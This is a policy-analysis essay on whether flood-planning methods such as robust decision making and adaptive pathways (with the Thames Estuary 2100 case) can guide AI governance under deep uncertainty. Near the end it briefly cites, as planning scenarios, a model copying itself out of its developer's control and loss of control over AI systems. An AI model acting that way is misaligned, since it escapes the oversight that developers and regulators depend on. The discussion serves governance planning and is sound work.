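# Limits of adaptive planning methods for fast, strategic and irreversible AI developments

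## How adaptive planning works and what it assumes

Adaptive planning is a family of methods for making decisions whose effects last for decades and depend on conditions nobody can forecast with confidence. A planner takes some actions at once, monitors a few indicators, and prepares further actions, each to start when an indicator reaches a set level. Water engineers and climate researchers did most of the work of developing these methods, and flood defence, coastal management and fresh water supply are still among their main uses. The ideas go back at least to 1927, when the philosopher John Dewey argued that governments should treat policies as experiments and learn from the results. In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued that because nobody knows the side effects of a technology still under development, decisions about it should be easy to correct.

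Governments and companies now face decisions of this kind about artificial intelligence. Since 2023 several leading AI companies have published if-then commitments, promises to take a stated action if a stated condition is met, which closely resemble a flood planner's prepared responses. Some people think the water planners' methods suit AI as they are, and others think they need modifying. A third group thinks some steps in AI development are dangerous enough that governments should rule them out beforehand. The dispute depends on how fast AI changes, how rival firms and states respond to each other, and whether anyone can undo the worst mistakes. These issues cause flood planners little trouble because of how their methods work.

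### Why planners gave up the single forecast

The traditional way to plan a dike or a reservoir is to pick the most likely future, often by extending past trends, and design the best plan for it. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013), which set out one of the best-known adaptive methods, points out that such a plan is likely to fail if the future turns out differently. A more cautious planner can look for a fixed plan that gives acceptable results in most plausible futures, but that plan too will fail outside a certain range of conditions. Either way, officials end up revising the plan as they learn, usually without preparation, and today's planner cannot predict those revisions either.

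When a new generation of climate scenarios came out in the Netherlands, officials had to change regulations and update plans based on the old ones, so researchers looked for a method that depended less on any particular set of scenarios. They reversed the usual order of analysis by first asking how much sea-level rise the existing defences could withstand, then when that much rise might occur. With this method, a new scenario changes the estimated date but not the analysis of the defences. Planners in the United Kingdom arrived at a similar approach for the Thames.

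Adaptive planners face what specialists call deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. For example, a planner who needs to know how much Antarctic ice will melt by 2100 has several models and no agreed way of weighting them. An insurer's uncertainty is not deep in this sense, because the insurer has good figures for how many houses will burn next year, even without knowing which ones. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) treats disagreement about values as a source of deep uncertainty in its own right, since two people with the same forecast may still disagree about whether to protect farmland or wetland.

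### Robust decision making

Robust decision making (RDM) is a method that Robert Lempert and other researchers developed at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. Analysts start with a few candidate policies, a definition of success and a simulation model of the system. They give a range of values, instead of a probability, to each input that nobody can estimate with confidence, such as the speed of sea-level rise, the cost of construction or the number of people who will move onto a floodplain. A computer draws hundreds or thousands of combinations of values from these ranges, each representing one possible future, and simulates every policy in every future.

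Analysts then score the policies, commonly in one of two ways. Regret is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best candidate would have done. If V(p, f) is the value of policy p in future f, the regret of p in f is the largest V(q, f) among all candidates q, minus V(p, f). A satisficing score is the share of futures in which the policy meets a minimum standard. A policy counts as robust if it has low regret in almost every future or meets the minimum standard in nearly all of them.

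After scoring the policies, the analyst takes all the futures in which a policy failed and looks for the few input conditions they have in common, a procedure known as scenario discovery. For example, a reservoir plan might fail almost only when demand grows by more than a third and summers are dry. The analyst then revises the policy to cope with those conditions, or adds a prepared response to them, and runs the whole exercise again. Decision-makers receive a short list of policies and the circumstances in which each one breaks down. They still have to judge whether those circumstances are likely enough, or bad enough, to justify the cost of guarding against them, but this is a much narrower question than what the future will be.

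The share of futures in which a policy passes depends on the ranges the analyst chose, so it is not a probability of success. The search can find only failures that the model can produce, and more runs will not reveal a kind of failure that the modellers left out.

### Adaptive pathways

RDM tests whether a policy holds up, while adaptive pathways focus more on order and timing: which action comes now, which can wait, and which later choices an early action rules out. Haasnoot and colleagues published a ten-step version in 2013 and illustrated it with the IJsselmeer, the lake that stores fresh water for large parts of the Netherlands.

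Planners first turn their objectives into measurable targets. For the IJsselmeer these were no floods over the next hundred years, a water shortage no more than about once in ten years, and no damage to nature. They compare the present system with a range of scenarios to see where it will miss the targets, and list possible actions. For each action they look for the threshold, which the pathways literature calls an adaptation tipping point: the level of change at which the action no longer meets the targets. They then use the scenarios to estimate a rough range of dates when the threshold will be reached. It is enough to know, for example, that an action will probably last 50 years, and certainly between 40 and 60.

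After identifying the thresholds, the planners draw a map that looks like a metro plan. Each action is a line that ends in a terminal where the action reaches its threshold, and transfer stations mark where planners can switch to another line. On the IJsselmeer map, raising the lake to a level of +0.1 m needs no new structures and works until 2050–2060. Raising it to +0.6 m works until 2070–2090 and to +1.1 m beyond 2100, but this requires rebuilding regional waterworks and harms shallow-water habitat. Other lines reduce demand, for instance by switching to crops that tolerate drought or salt. The planners rule out illogical sequences, such as starting with the largest works, which may never prove necessary and which the government can still build later.

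Several routes usually remain, and people with different values prefer different ones. Haasnoot and colleagues mapped the routes preferred by people who trust government control, people who put nature and equity first, and people who trust markets and technology. All three groups could accept more efficient regional water use as the first step, so a disagreement about the distant future need not delay the first decision.

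The remaining steps turn the map into a workable plan. The planners choose signposts, the indicators they will monitor to check whether the plan still holds. For each signpost they set a trigger, the level at which a prepared action must start. Most actions take years to have any effect, so the trigger has to come before the threshold by at least the lead time, the interval between deciding on an action and its taking effect. The plan also includes actions to take now solely to keep later choices open. Around the IJsselmeer, these include building rules that leave room for a higher lake and, when old sluices are due for replacement, installing new ones that can cope with a higher lake. The planners start the first actions and hold back the others until a trigger is reached.

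Choosing a signpost is hard. Land use, population and sea level change gradually and are fairly easy to follow. Peak river flows matter more for floods, but they vary so much from year to year that they can mask a change in the climate for a long time. Estimates of thresholds also change. The first IJsselmeer analysis estimated that the existing arrangements would last about 30 years, while newer model results suggest closer to 50.

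### An illustrative dike

Some invented numbers show how these parts fit together. Suppose a dike fails once the sea has risen 0.50 m above today's level, a replacement takes 20 years to plan and build, and the sea rises 10 mm a year. During those 20 years the sea rises 0.20 m, so work has to begin when it stands at +0.30 m. The threshold is +0.50 m, the lead time is 20 years and the trigger is +0.30 m. In general, for a steady rise,

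trigger = threshold − (rate of change × lead time),

though a quantity that grows exponentially needs a different formula. The sea reaches the trigger in year 30, and the new dike is ready in year 50, just as the old one would fail.

Now suppose that the rise doubles to 20 mm a year when the sea reaches the trigger. The remaining 0.20 m takes 10 years, half the time needed for a new dike. The old dike fails in year 40. By the time the new one is ready, the sea stands at +0.70 m and the land has lacked adequate protection for ten years. The planners measured correctly and acted on the day they had promised, but they had based the trigger on the earlier rate of rise, when safety depended on the rate after the trigger was reached.

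An RDM analysis would find this weakness before construction began. It would test the policy "start at +0.30 m" across many futures with different rates of sea-level rise and building times, and show that the policy fails whenever the sea rises more than 0.20 m during construction. The planners could lower the trigger to +0.10 m, which would leave enough time even if the rate doubled to 20 mm a year, but if it stays at 10 mm a year, the dike will be finished 20 years before it is needed. Or they could shorten the lead time by buying the land and completing the design now. If construction then takes 10 years, the +0.30 m trigger is early enough even at 20 mm a year. They should also allow for the delay in detecting the rise. If surveys take place only every five years, the sea may already be 0.05 m past the trigger when it is measured, so a careful planner would lower the trigger from +0.30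 m to +0.25 m.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has a real plan of this sort, Thames Estuary 2100, published in 2012 by the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk from the sea and main rivers in England. The plan's defences include 330 km of walls and embankments and nine major barriers and gates. The largest is the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates in east London that operators close against storm tides. The defences protect 1.42 million people and their homes, worth £321 billion, according to the agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021).

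One of the plan's thresholds is an average of about 50 barrier closures a year, beyond which engineers no longer have time to maintain the barrier properly. The remedy is to raise the walls upstream so that operators can let higher tides through. The number of closures is a poor signpost because it varies so much from year to year. There were 50 in the year to mid-2014, but only two other years between the barrier's opening in 1982 and 2020 had more than ten, and the review found no statistically significant increase. The Agency therefore estimates when closures will reach the limit from the average height of spring tides, which changes more smoothly. River flows were also hard to interpret. Although 93% of the flows that the Agency analysed had increased over 30 years, it could not tell whether this was a lasting change or natural variation.

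Sea level is a clearer signal. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, it rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, and by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. The highest scenario in the national projections is a rise of 1.15 m between 1990 and 2100, an average of a little over 10 mm a year, which is close to the figure for the imaginary dike. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes how officials check the indicators every five years and update the whole plan every ten.

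The first full update, in 2023, kept the required wall heights but changed several dates, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| | Plan of 2012 | Update of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Planning time for that work | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
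| Choose the barrier's long-term future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option operating | 2070 | 2070 |

Lead times account for much of this. London still needs a new or improved barrier by the same date, but the Agency decided that planning and approval would take longer than it had allowed, so the gap between choosing a barrier and operating it grew from 20 years to 30. For the upstream walls, the 2021 review had already pointed to an earlier date, because the Agency had adopted a higher projection and a higher starting level for spring tides. The observed rise was still roughly in line with the original plan, and the Environment Agency's five-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), had judged a much faster rise than the plan projected unlikely. So the date for the walls moved because the planners chose to be more cautious and had better measurements, where one might have expected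 a trigger to move it.

Keeping choices open costs money. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the barrier, from upgrading the present one to building a new one further downstream with two sets of gates and locks. Four of them have very similar costs and benefits. Until officials choose, they need land rights for all of them, in an estuary where land is in very high demand. The agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the plan from 2023 to 2100 at about £16.2 billion, around 50% more than the 2012 estimate, partly because of inflation and partly because the defences are deteriorating faster than expected.

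### What ten years of use showed

The Thames plan is one of the better cases. A 2024 review by Haasnoot and colleagues covers the wider record. In August 2023 they collected all 1,442 papers with a digital identifier that cited at least one of three founding papers on adaptive pathways. They kept those that contained a pathways case, a development of the method or a review, added a few more from references, and studied 238 in depth. Two of the reviewers had written one of the founding papers and so had good reason to favor the method, which makes their criticisms stronger evidence than their praise.

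The pathways approach is widely used. Of the 238 papers, 167 contained a case study, most often on coasts, farming and forestry, or urban planning and drainage. Official guidance in the Netherlands, New Zealand, Australia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere recommends pathways. The reviewers report that the approach helped people see options they had missed and notice which early choices would close off later ones. But only 68 of the case studies involved stakeholders, and the reviewers caution that involving them does not mean an adaptive plan followed. Thorough applications cluster in places with multi-year programmes and funding, such as the Netherlands, New Zealand, London, New York and Bangladesh. Few pathways anywhere have been fully implemented.

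Adaptive planning depends on monitoring, but research on how to monitor is limited. Eighteen papers identified indicators to monitor, and 13 set the values that would trigger the next action, mostly in computer models. The reviewers say the field still lacks methods for deciding what to monitor and how to turn data into signals. These threshold values are also hard to set because officials often disagree about how much risk is acceptable or prefer to leave the target vague.

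Institutions hinder adaptive planning at least as much as measurement problems do. Planning law is mostly written for fixed plans, developers want quick returns, and politicians serve short terms. American law allows agencies to write adaptive plans for water management, but courts have rejected some for failing to specify how the agency would meet its legal duties. In one study of planning for sea-level rise, participants came to understand the uncertainties better but then used them to justify a fixed solution, partly because they did not want to prescribe future actions that might be hard to enforce. Residents along the Hutt River in New Zealand asked the authorities to move people out and make room for the river immediately, because the money was available then and might not be later. They doubted that a promise to act at a future trigger would still hold when the trigger was reached,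 and their doubt seems reasonable given the record on implementation.

The weakness of adaptive pathways that matters most for AI is how they treat other actors. Haasnoot and colleagues write that most pathways take "a social planner's perspective (one agent who does good for all)", whereas real adaptation involves many parties with different values, whose actions affect one another. They call for pathways that include those interactions. Researchers have begun to redesign pathway maps for several actors, but in 2024 this was still mostly a research agenda.

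There is also little direct evidence that adaptive plans beat the alternatives. James Dewar and colleagues observed in 1993 that a fair test would need a competing plan running alongside, but an estuary can follow only one plan at a time. The 2013 paper relied on a simplified version of a real Dutch problem and on expert judgement, because no fast enough model of the lower Rhine existed. The Thames plan will not reach its largest decision until 2040. The record does support the claim that planners find the method useful for thinking, but carry out its later steps much less often than they plan them.

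### Three assumptions

Flood planners can rely on three features of their problem that they seldom have to defend.

Adaptive planning assumes that change is visible, and slow relative to the lead time for a response. London has been able to allow 30 years to choose and build its next barrier because tide gauge records go back more than a century and the sea takes decades to rise by half a metre. The 2024 review recommends pathways for decisions with a lifespan of several decades and impacts that build up gradually. In the dike example, the plan failed even though everyone followed it exactly, because the speed of change doubled once within the lead time. For AI, the corresponding question is whether a company or government can foresee a dangerous ability and put safeguards in place before it arrives.

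Adaptive planning assumes that the system does not react to the plan as an opponent would. The sea rises at the same speed whatever London decides to build. People do respond to flood plans, and planners take this into account. The IJsselmeer signposts, for example, include changes in what farmers grow and how much water upstream users take. But a farmer who switches crops is not trying to defeat the plan. A competitor who knows where the trigger lies might stay just below it, hide how close they are to it, or speed up to get past it before the response takes effect. Planners can monitor other people's actions, but this is of limited help if those people choose their actions with that monitoring in mind.

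Adaptive planning assumes that errors can be corrected. When the Environment Agency concluded that it had allowed too little time for planning, it brought a decision forward by ten years and lost very little. Floods do permanent harm, and a high dike can commit a region to living behind dikes for generations, but the authority that made the mistake normally still exists afterwards and has the means to build something better. The method relies on this each time it postpones a costly step until a signpost gives more information. With AI, a developer might release a dangerous system that nobody can recall, or lose control of one, and the next scheduled review may come too late to correct the error.

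## The view that the methods fit AI as they stand

People who would apply the water planners' methods to AI unchanged argue that planners adopted these methods to cope with deep uncertainty, and that AI involves at least as much of it as any river does. On this view, a government that builds its AI policy around one forecast repeats the mistake of an engineer who designs a dike for the most likely flood.

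### Why AI counts as deep uncertainty

Experts have no agreed model of how AI will develop. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed forecasts of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They found that experts with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. In early 2026, prediction markets and models of growth in computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s, while some heads of leading AI companies expected such systems within one to four years. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human labour.

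Forecasts are also unstable. The 2047 median was 13 years earlier than the figure from a survey a year before. A government that had planned around the 38 years implied by the earlier survey would have lost a third of that time in twelve months. Individual experts can be just as wrong. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of the mathematician Terence Tao, who expected a set of very hard problems called FrontierMath to "resist AIs for several years at least". OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25% of them, compared with 2% for earlier models.

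Regulators can build a forecast into a rule without intending to. If they regulate only models trained with at least a certain amount of computing power, they assume that progress comes from larger training runs. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, points out that much recent progress has come from further training after the main run and from giving models more computing power while they answer. Regulators who track only the size of the main run will probably miss some of this progress.

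Disagreement about values is as much a problem in AI planning as in coastal planning. Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast but make different choices because they weigh security against innovation differently.

Sarma and colleagues propose asking "how should we prepare for a range of possible AI futures?" instead of when advanced AI will arrive. They compare this with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. Robert Lempert, one of the developers of RDM, argues more generally in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that experts who bring predictions to a deeply uncertain problem can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Xavier relies on scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.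 The scenarios range from a plateau in AI progress to an acceleration. In early 2026 the OECD judged the evidence too weak to rule out any of them, so Xavier wants public bodies to write rules that remain usable whether progress slows, continues or speeds up.

Some organisations already plan this way, though without simulations. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a workshop at which 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international bodies mapped two very different futures and looked for actions worth taking in either. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and on keeping its long-term options open.

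*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series of articles on the Effective Altruism Forum for AI governance researchers, makes the most direct proposal to apply the computational methods to AI. It gives three reasons besides uncertainty. AI and society change each other, which simulations with many interacting actors can represent. Companies, regulators and users want different things, so a method that scores each goal separately is useful. And because AI keeps changing, governments need policies that can withstand disruption and adapt to it, and these methods help analysts find such policies. Simulating many actors also offers a reply to the complaint that adaptive pathways assume a single well-meaning planner, since analysts can include the other parties in the model.

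### Early action, adaptive rules and lower thresholds

Kolt and colleagues, two legal scholars and a mathematician, reach a similar position through complexity theory, the study of systems whose many parts interact in ways that make the whole hard to predict. They consider AI such a system. A defect in one widely used model spreads to the products that other companies build on it, and errors may compound when developers train new models on the output of old ones. Because neither engineers nor officials can reliably forecast effects like these, Kolt and colleagues set out three requirements for regulation.

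Regulators need the capacity to act early and on a large scale. Closing borders in a pandemic works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. Kolt and colleagues expect some AI harms to follow the same course, so the case for strong action may weaken even as the evidence improves, because the action would no longer work. Scale matters because a flaw in a popular share-trading tool, for instance, would affect very many firms and markets. Human inspectors could not check them all, so regulators might have to use automated oversight despite its shortcomings.

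Regulators also need rules that adapt. Kolt and colleagues explicitly take this idea from climate policy and environmental management, where institutions revise their methods as information arrives but keep their overall goals. They list four prominent frameworks that already allow for change.

| Framework | Legal force | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Risk Management Framework, January 2023 | Voluntary | The standards agency NIST calls it a "living document" and reviews it regularly, with public comment |
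| China's interim measures on generative AI, August 2023 | Binding on providers | A general AI law, in draft since March 2024, is likely to replace them |
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | Binding on agencies, with reporting duties | Any president can amend or revoke it, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, August 2024 | Binding across sectors | The Act itself is hard to amend, but officials can change some key provisions, and standards and a code of practice add detail |

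None of the four specifies what information would lead to a change. The EU can add a type of system to its list of high-risk uses, for example, but Kolt and colleagues find it unclear what the EU would have to learn before doing so. They do not see this as necessarily a defect, because nobody can write rules for every situation and open-ended standards leave regulators room to respond.

A flood planner would probably disagree, because triggers exist to settle such questions beforehand. The American order also suggests what can happen without a trigger, since its rules changed after an election and no agreed measurement of AI had to change first. Kolt and colleagues themselves complain that regulators often avoid deciding by waiting for complete evidence, and wide discretion makes that easier.

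Xavier's framework is closer to the flood planners' approach. A public body monitors what AI systems can do and sorts each use by type of risk, sector and whether errors are reversible. It then sets if-then triggers, much like those in the AI companies' safety policies, so that certain capabilities or patterns of misuse automatically lead to tighter access, independent review or suspension. Several safeguards operate at once in case one fails, and each important project includes a plan for reorganising the work around it. Officials review the whole arrangement every three or six months, while the Thames planners check their indicators every five years.

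Xavier does not give a level for any trigger, however, and acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework. Sarma and colleagues are more specific, suggesting as examples AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or AI that automates more than half of AI research. But reaching either level would only lead officials to revise their assumptions, and a Thames planner would also want to know what action they would then take.

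Kolt and colleagues' third requirement would let regulators act on less evidence than usual. Officials could tighten a safety standard based on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Kolt and colleagues argue that acting too late often causes a different kind of loss than acting too early. Suppose a harm starts at 1 unit and doubles every month, while safeguards cost 1 unit a month. Installing the safeguards six months too early wastes 6 units, but installing them six months too late lets the harm grow to 64.

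Kolt and colleagues accept that this argument applies only to harms that spread in this way. They tell regulators to look first at how closely an AI system connects to others, and leave the application to particular cases for future work. The argument also assumes that the cost of acting early adds up rather than compounds, which seems reasonable for extra safeguards but much less so for a strict limit on what companies may build. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) simulated the years 2025 to 2045 with and without autonomous AI agents. With them, the economy grew on average 3.8 percentage points a year faster and ended about 3.6 times as large. Lost growth compounds too, although Sytsma assumed that developers had solved the safety problems.

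Kolt and colleagues concede that by the time people properly understand AI systems' abilities and effects, "it may be too late to intervene effectively". They propose acting on partial evidence, which works only if that evidence arrives in time. They also compare new AI abilities to phase transitions, such as water coming to the boil. If abilities do appear that abruptly, regulators may have no evidence to act on beforehand. Sarma and colleagues also concede that, if the shortest forecasts are right, much of the preparation they recommend "may be overtaken by events entirely". They take this as a reason to hurry, and want monitoring far more frequent than an annual assessment.

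### The missing study

If the methods fit AI as they stand, somebody should be able to apply one of them in full to the most important AI policies. No published study appears to have done so for the safety of the most capable AI systems. In 2023, a reader of the forum series asked its author for an example, and the author knew of none.

The *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* series sketches what a study might look like. Analysts would list the uncertain inputs, such as the pace of capability gains, the number of secret AI projects and the public's willingness to push back. They would list the available measures, including audits, licences, monitoring of the chip supply and money for safety research. They would also choose several outcomes to track, such as harm from AI systems, the cost of compliance and the rate of progress.

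An agent-based model would connect all of these by simulating many actors, here AI companies, governments and members of the public, each with its own rules of behaviour. A search algorithm would combine measures into policies and keep those that no other policy beats on one outcome without doing worse on another. The analysts would then follow the usual RDM cycle of finding failures and revising the policies, using tens of thousands of futures.

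The difficulty lies in the rules of behaviour. Engineers can check a model of a river against measured water levels, but there are few comparable records of how an AI company responds to a licensing system, and secret projects are hard to count. RDM can do without probabilities, but analysts still need to know roughly how the inputs produce the outcomes. Forecasts of AI progress also influence that progress, as Sarma and colleagues describe. A prediction of rapid progress attracts money and talent, which may speed it up.

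Several authors want governments to build such models anyway. According to *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025), the EU wrote its AI Act after consultation, impact assessment and legal analysis, but did not simulate how companies might adapt to it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that even simplified models can help reveal unintended consequences before a rule takes effect. This modest claim is fairly convincing and does not require the model to rank policies correctly.

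The closest thing to a full study is Sytsma (2025), *Managing AI's Economic Future*, which applies RDM to tax-like incentives for and against automation. The model separates automation that displaces human workers from automation that improves processes machines already carry out. Sytsma tested 81 packages of incentives in thousands of futures, varying the rate of automation, the productivity gains and how far different tasks depend on one another. Sytsma judged the packages by growth in income, growth in inequality, regret, and the share of futures in which a package met its goal.

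All the best packages, whatever the goal, included strong incentives for improving existing automation. Whether to encourage new automation as strongly depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads without help. Scenario discovery is meant to produce this sort of result, which replaces a general argument about the future with two questions that economists can investigate. But none of the study's measures of success covers accidents, misuse or loss of control over an AI system. The study is good evidence that RDM works on an AI question for which economists already have a model.

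Other work tests AI safety policies without the simulations. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing out a plausible scenario in which a proposal makes the world better, and reports that many proposals fail at this step. Rich Girven and colleagues at RAND have run 52 two-hour exercises in which officials, researchers and company staff play through one of nine AI crises. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) starts with scenarios and policy measures that members of the public evaluated, and uses language models to extend the evaluation to many more. All three methods can expose a weak policy, but exercises and written scenarios cover only a few futures, and a language model's judgement of a scenario does not replace a model of how the policy works.

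### A small example of regret

An example with invented numbers shows what a full study would have to settle. Suppose a government can set no rule for advanced AI, a fixed cap on how powerful a system companies may build, or a looser cap that it tightens when a warning signal appears. AI may progress slowly, progress fast, or make a sudden jump that takes it past the danger point before the government can respond to the signal. The payoffs below are in arbitrary units, and regret is again the shortfall from the best policy in each future.

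| Policy | Slow | Fast | Sudden jump | Largest regret | Largest regret without the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | −20 | −50 | 50 | 25 |
| Fixed cap | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Cap tightened on a signal | 9 | 5 | −40 | 40 | 1 |

The best available payoffs are 10 in the slow future, 5 in the fast one and 0 after a jump, so the adaptive cap has regrets of 1, 0 and 40. It does very well as long as the signal comes in time, but after a jump it does almost as badly as no rule. The fixed cap has regrets of 4, 1 and 0, so an analyst who wants to minimize the largest regret would choose it. That analyst would choose the adaptive cap only if the jump were left out, because its largest regret would then be 1, compared with 4 for the fixed cap. Adding thousands more slow and fast futures with the same payoffs would not change either result.

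A satisficing score can hide the problem even when the analyst includes the jump. Suppose 495 of 1,000 futures are slow, 495 are fast and 10 contain a jump, and a policy succeeds if it earns at least 5. The adaptive cap then succeeds in 99% of futures and the fixed cap in 49.5%. If a policy only has to avoid a loss, the fixed cap succeeds in all of them and the adaptive cap still succeeds in 99%.

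Supporters of direct transfer reasonably object that anybody can defeat any policy by inventing a bad enough future. In the discussion of *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, the opening article of the forum series, the author calls a focus on "hyper-unrealistic worst cases" counter-productive and says that choosing relevant scenarios takes both method and judgement. But supporters can hardly dismiss a sudden jump in AI abilities as hyper-unrealistic, because Kolt and colleagues stress that abilities can seem to emerge suddenly, and Sarma and colleagues want monitoring systems that can detect discontinuities.

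They can also reply that RDM has worked as intended by finding the one future in which the adaptive cap fails, and that the analyst should now improve the policy. That is right, but the improvement has to be large. To beat the fixed cap on largest regret, the revised policy must lose less than 4 after a jump, instead of 40, and still earn more than 6 if progress is slow. A better signal will not achieve this if the jump comes without warning. The government would need some protection in force beforehand, which would make the policy more like the fixed cap.

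The government could instead reject largest regret as too pessimistic a criterion and weigh the futures by their probability. If slow and fast progress are equally likely, the adaptive cap earns an average of 2 units more than the fixed cap when no jump occurs and 40 fewer when one does. It has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of a jump is below 1 in 21, or just under 5%. An adviser who puts that chance at 1% should recommend the adaptive cap, and one who puts it at 10% should recommend the fixed cap. RDM lets them trace their disagreement to this one probability, but it doesn't provide a way to determine whose estimate is right.

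## The view that the methods need modifying

Other people accept the case for adaptive planning but think the method, which was developed for estuaries, needs modifying before it can work for AI. They propose four changes: planning explicitly for several actors, filing emergency plans in advance, slowing AI development so that monitoring can keep up, and preparing society to absorb failures.

The formula for the dike, in which the trigger equals the threshold minus the rate of change times the lead time, shows how these proposals relate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI becomes seriously dangerous at 100 points on some scale of capability, that it gains 10 points a month, and that safeguards take four months to install. Work on the safeguards then has to begin at 60 points. It can begin at 80 if companies halve the speed of development, if better preparation cuts the lead time to two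 months, or if society becomes harder to hurt, so that serious harm starts at 120. A later trigger lets officials see more evidence before they act, which makes them less likely to act on a false alarm.

Slowing development lowers the rate, filing plans in advance shortens the lead time, and preparing for failure raises the threshold. Planning for several actors addresses whether the people who are supposed to act at 60 have the power and the will to do so, which the formula leaves out.

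### Planning for several actors

Haasnoot and colleagues conceded in 2024 that most adaptive pathways are designed as if one planner were acting for everybody's good. Roelich and Giesekam (2018) had already proposed a remedy in *Decision making under uncertainty in climate change mitigation*. They studied efforts to cut greenhouse gas emissions, where no organisation controls more than part of the system. They argue that a roadmap written as if one body controlled everything may overstate what its actions can achieve.

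Roelich and Giesekam keep the pathways method but change its early steps. Planners normally begin by describing the physical system, setting objectives and listing the gaps in their data and models. In the modified version, they also describe each actor's motives, its influence over others, and its agency, meaning what it can do given its resources and other people's decisions. They choose objectives that suit a range of actors and add uncertainties about people, such as how the public will see a measure. The people expected to carry out the plan then help compare the present with possible futures. Planners also consider a new type of action, "advocacy", which aims to draw in actors who are not yet doing anything.

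They tried this on the British construction industry. The UK's buildings and other structures accounted for 202 million tonnes of emissions in 2012, about 44 million of which came from making, transporting and assembling the materials for new ones. The government wanted to halve total emissions from the built environment by 2025, but these "embodied" emissions had risen since 2013 and no policy targeted them. No single department was responsible for them. One was accountable for the national emissions target, another wrote the building regulations, and others, such as the transport department, determined how much got built.

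Roelich and Giesekam drew an initial list of actions from published roadmaps and an industry workshop. In July 2015 they brought together clients, designers, contractors, policy makers and advocacy groups for four hours. The participants revised the list and considered whether each action suited the motives and powers of those who would take it. They also rated how effective, flexible and long-lasting the actions would be. They then arranged the actions in sequences, which the researchers assembled into pathways. Roelich and Giesekam concluded that plans need actions that match the actors' motives and powers, that advocacy has to build momentum before radical change is possible, and that the actors' influence on each other is crucial. They offer the case as an illustration, and one workshop cannot show that such a plan would cut emissions.

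An AI planner could use the same check. Suppose a plan has a trigger that tightens access to any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer can restrict a model that it runs on its own servers. A cloud provider can cut off a customer but may not know what the customer's model can do. A regulator may have the legal power to act but no access to the evidence. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, nobody can restrict it. A pathway map that showed who could take each action would reveal that last gap before the trigger was reached.

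The extra work is considerable, because every new actor brings objectives that the others must accommodate. A more serious objection is that some actors have reason to mislead the planners. A building contractor may dislike the cost of low-carbon cement but gains nothing if the whole plan fails, whereas an AI company or a state may gain a great deal if its rivals follow the plan and it does not. It therefore has reason to misdescribe its motives at the workshop. Planners could infer motives from conduct instead, which would make the map more accurate, but the map would still record motives at only one moment. The modification therefore removes the assumption of a single planner but does not account for how a rival changes course after reading the plan.

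### Filing plans before a crisis

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, starts from what each actor doesn't know about the others. Leading AI companies' policies already contain triggers, but each company's triggers cover only its own models and one type of hazard at a time. Mengesha gives examples that such policies miss. A model might copy itself out of its developer's control but fail to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is. Or a cyberattack might spread and disable the safety controls of biological laboratories. Several organisations would have to respond together without having discussed how beforehand.

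Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios and the rules for auditing responses to them. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file an if-then plan for the scenarios, stating the threshold at which they would act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The plans would be dated and follow a standard format, so that the registry's staff could compare them, find gaps and overlaps, and suggest improvements. Anyone could read the scenarios, but only the parties involved and the authority would see the plans. Drills and real incidents would supply new scenarios.

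Suppose thieves have copied a powerful model and are running it on rented computers. The developer plans to have the cloud provider wipe those computers within the hour, but the provider plans to leave them untouched as evidence for the police. Both plans are reasonable, and staff comparing them could spot the contradiction years before a theft. In terms of the dike formula, the parties would then have finished part of their response before the trigger.

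Mengesha supports the idea with experiments on climate cooperation, in which a group suffers a catastrophe unless its members together contribute enough to avoid crossing a threshold. When players are unsure where the threshold lies or what crossing it would do, their contributions collapse, even if they want to cooperate. Mengesha attributes this to each player no longer expecting the others to contribute. A registry could help by showing everyone what the others intend, but it would not show where the threshold lies, and in the experiments that uncertainty set off the collapse in contributions.

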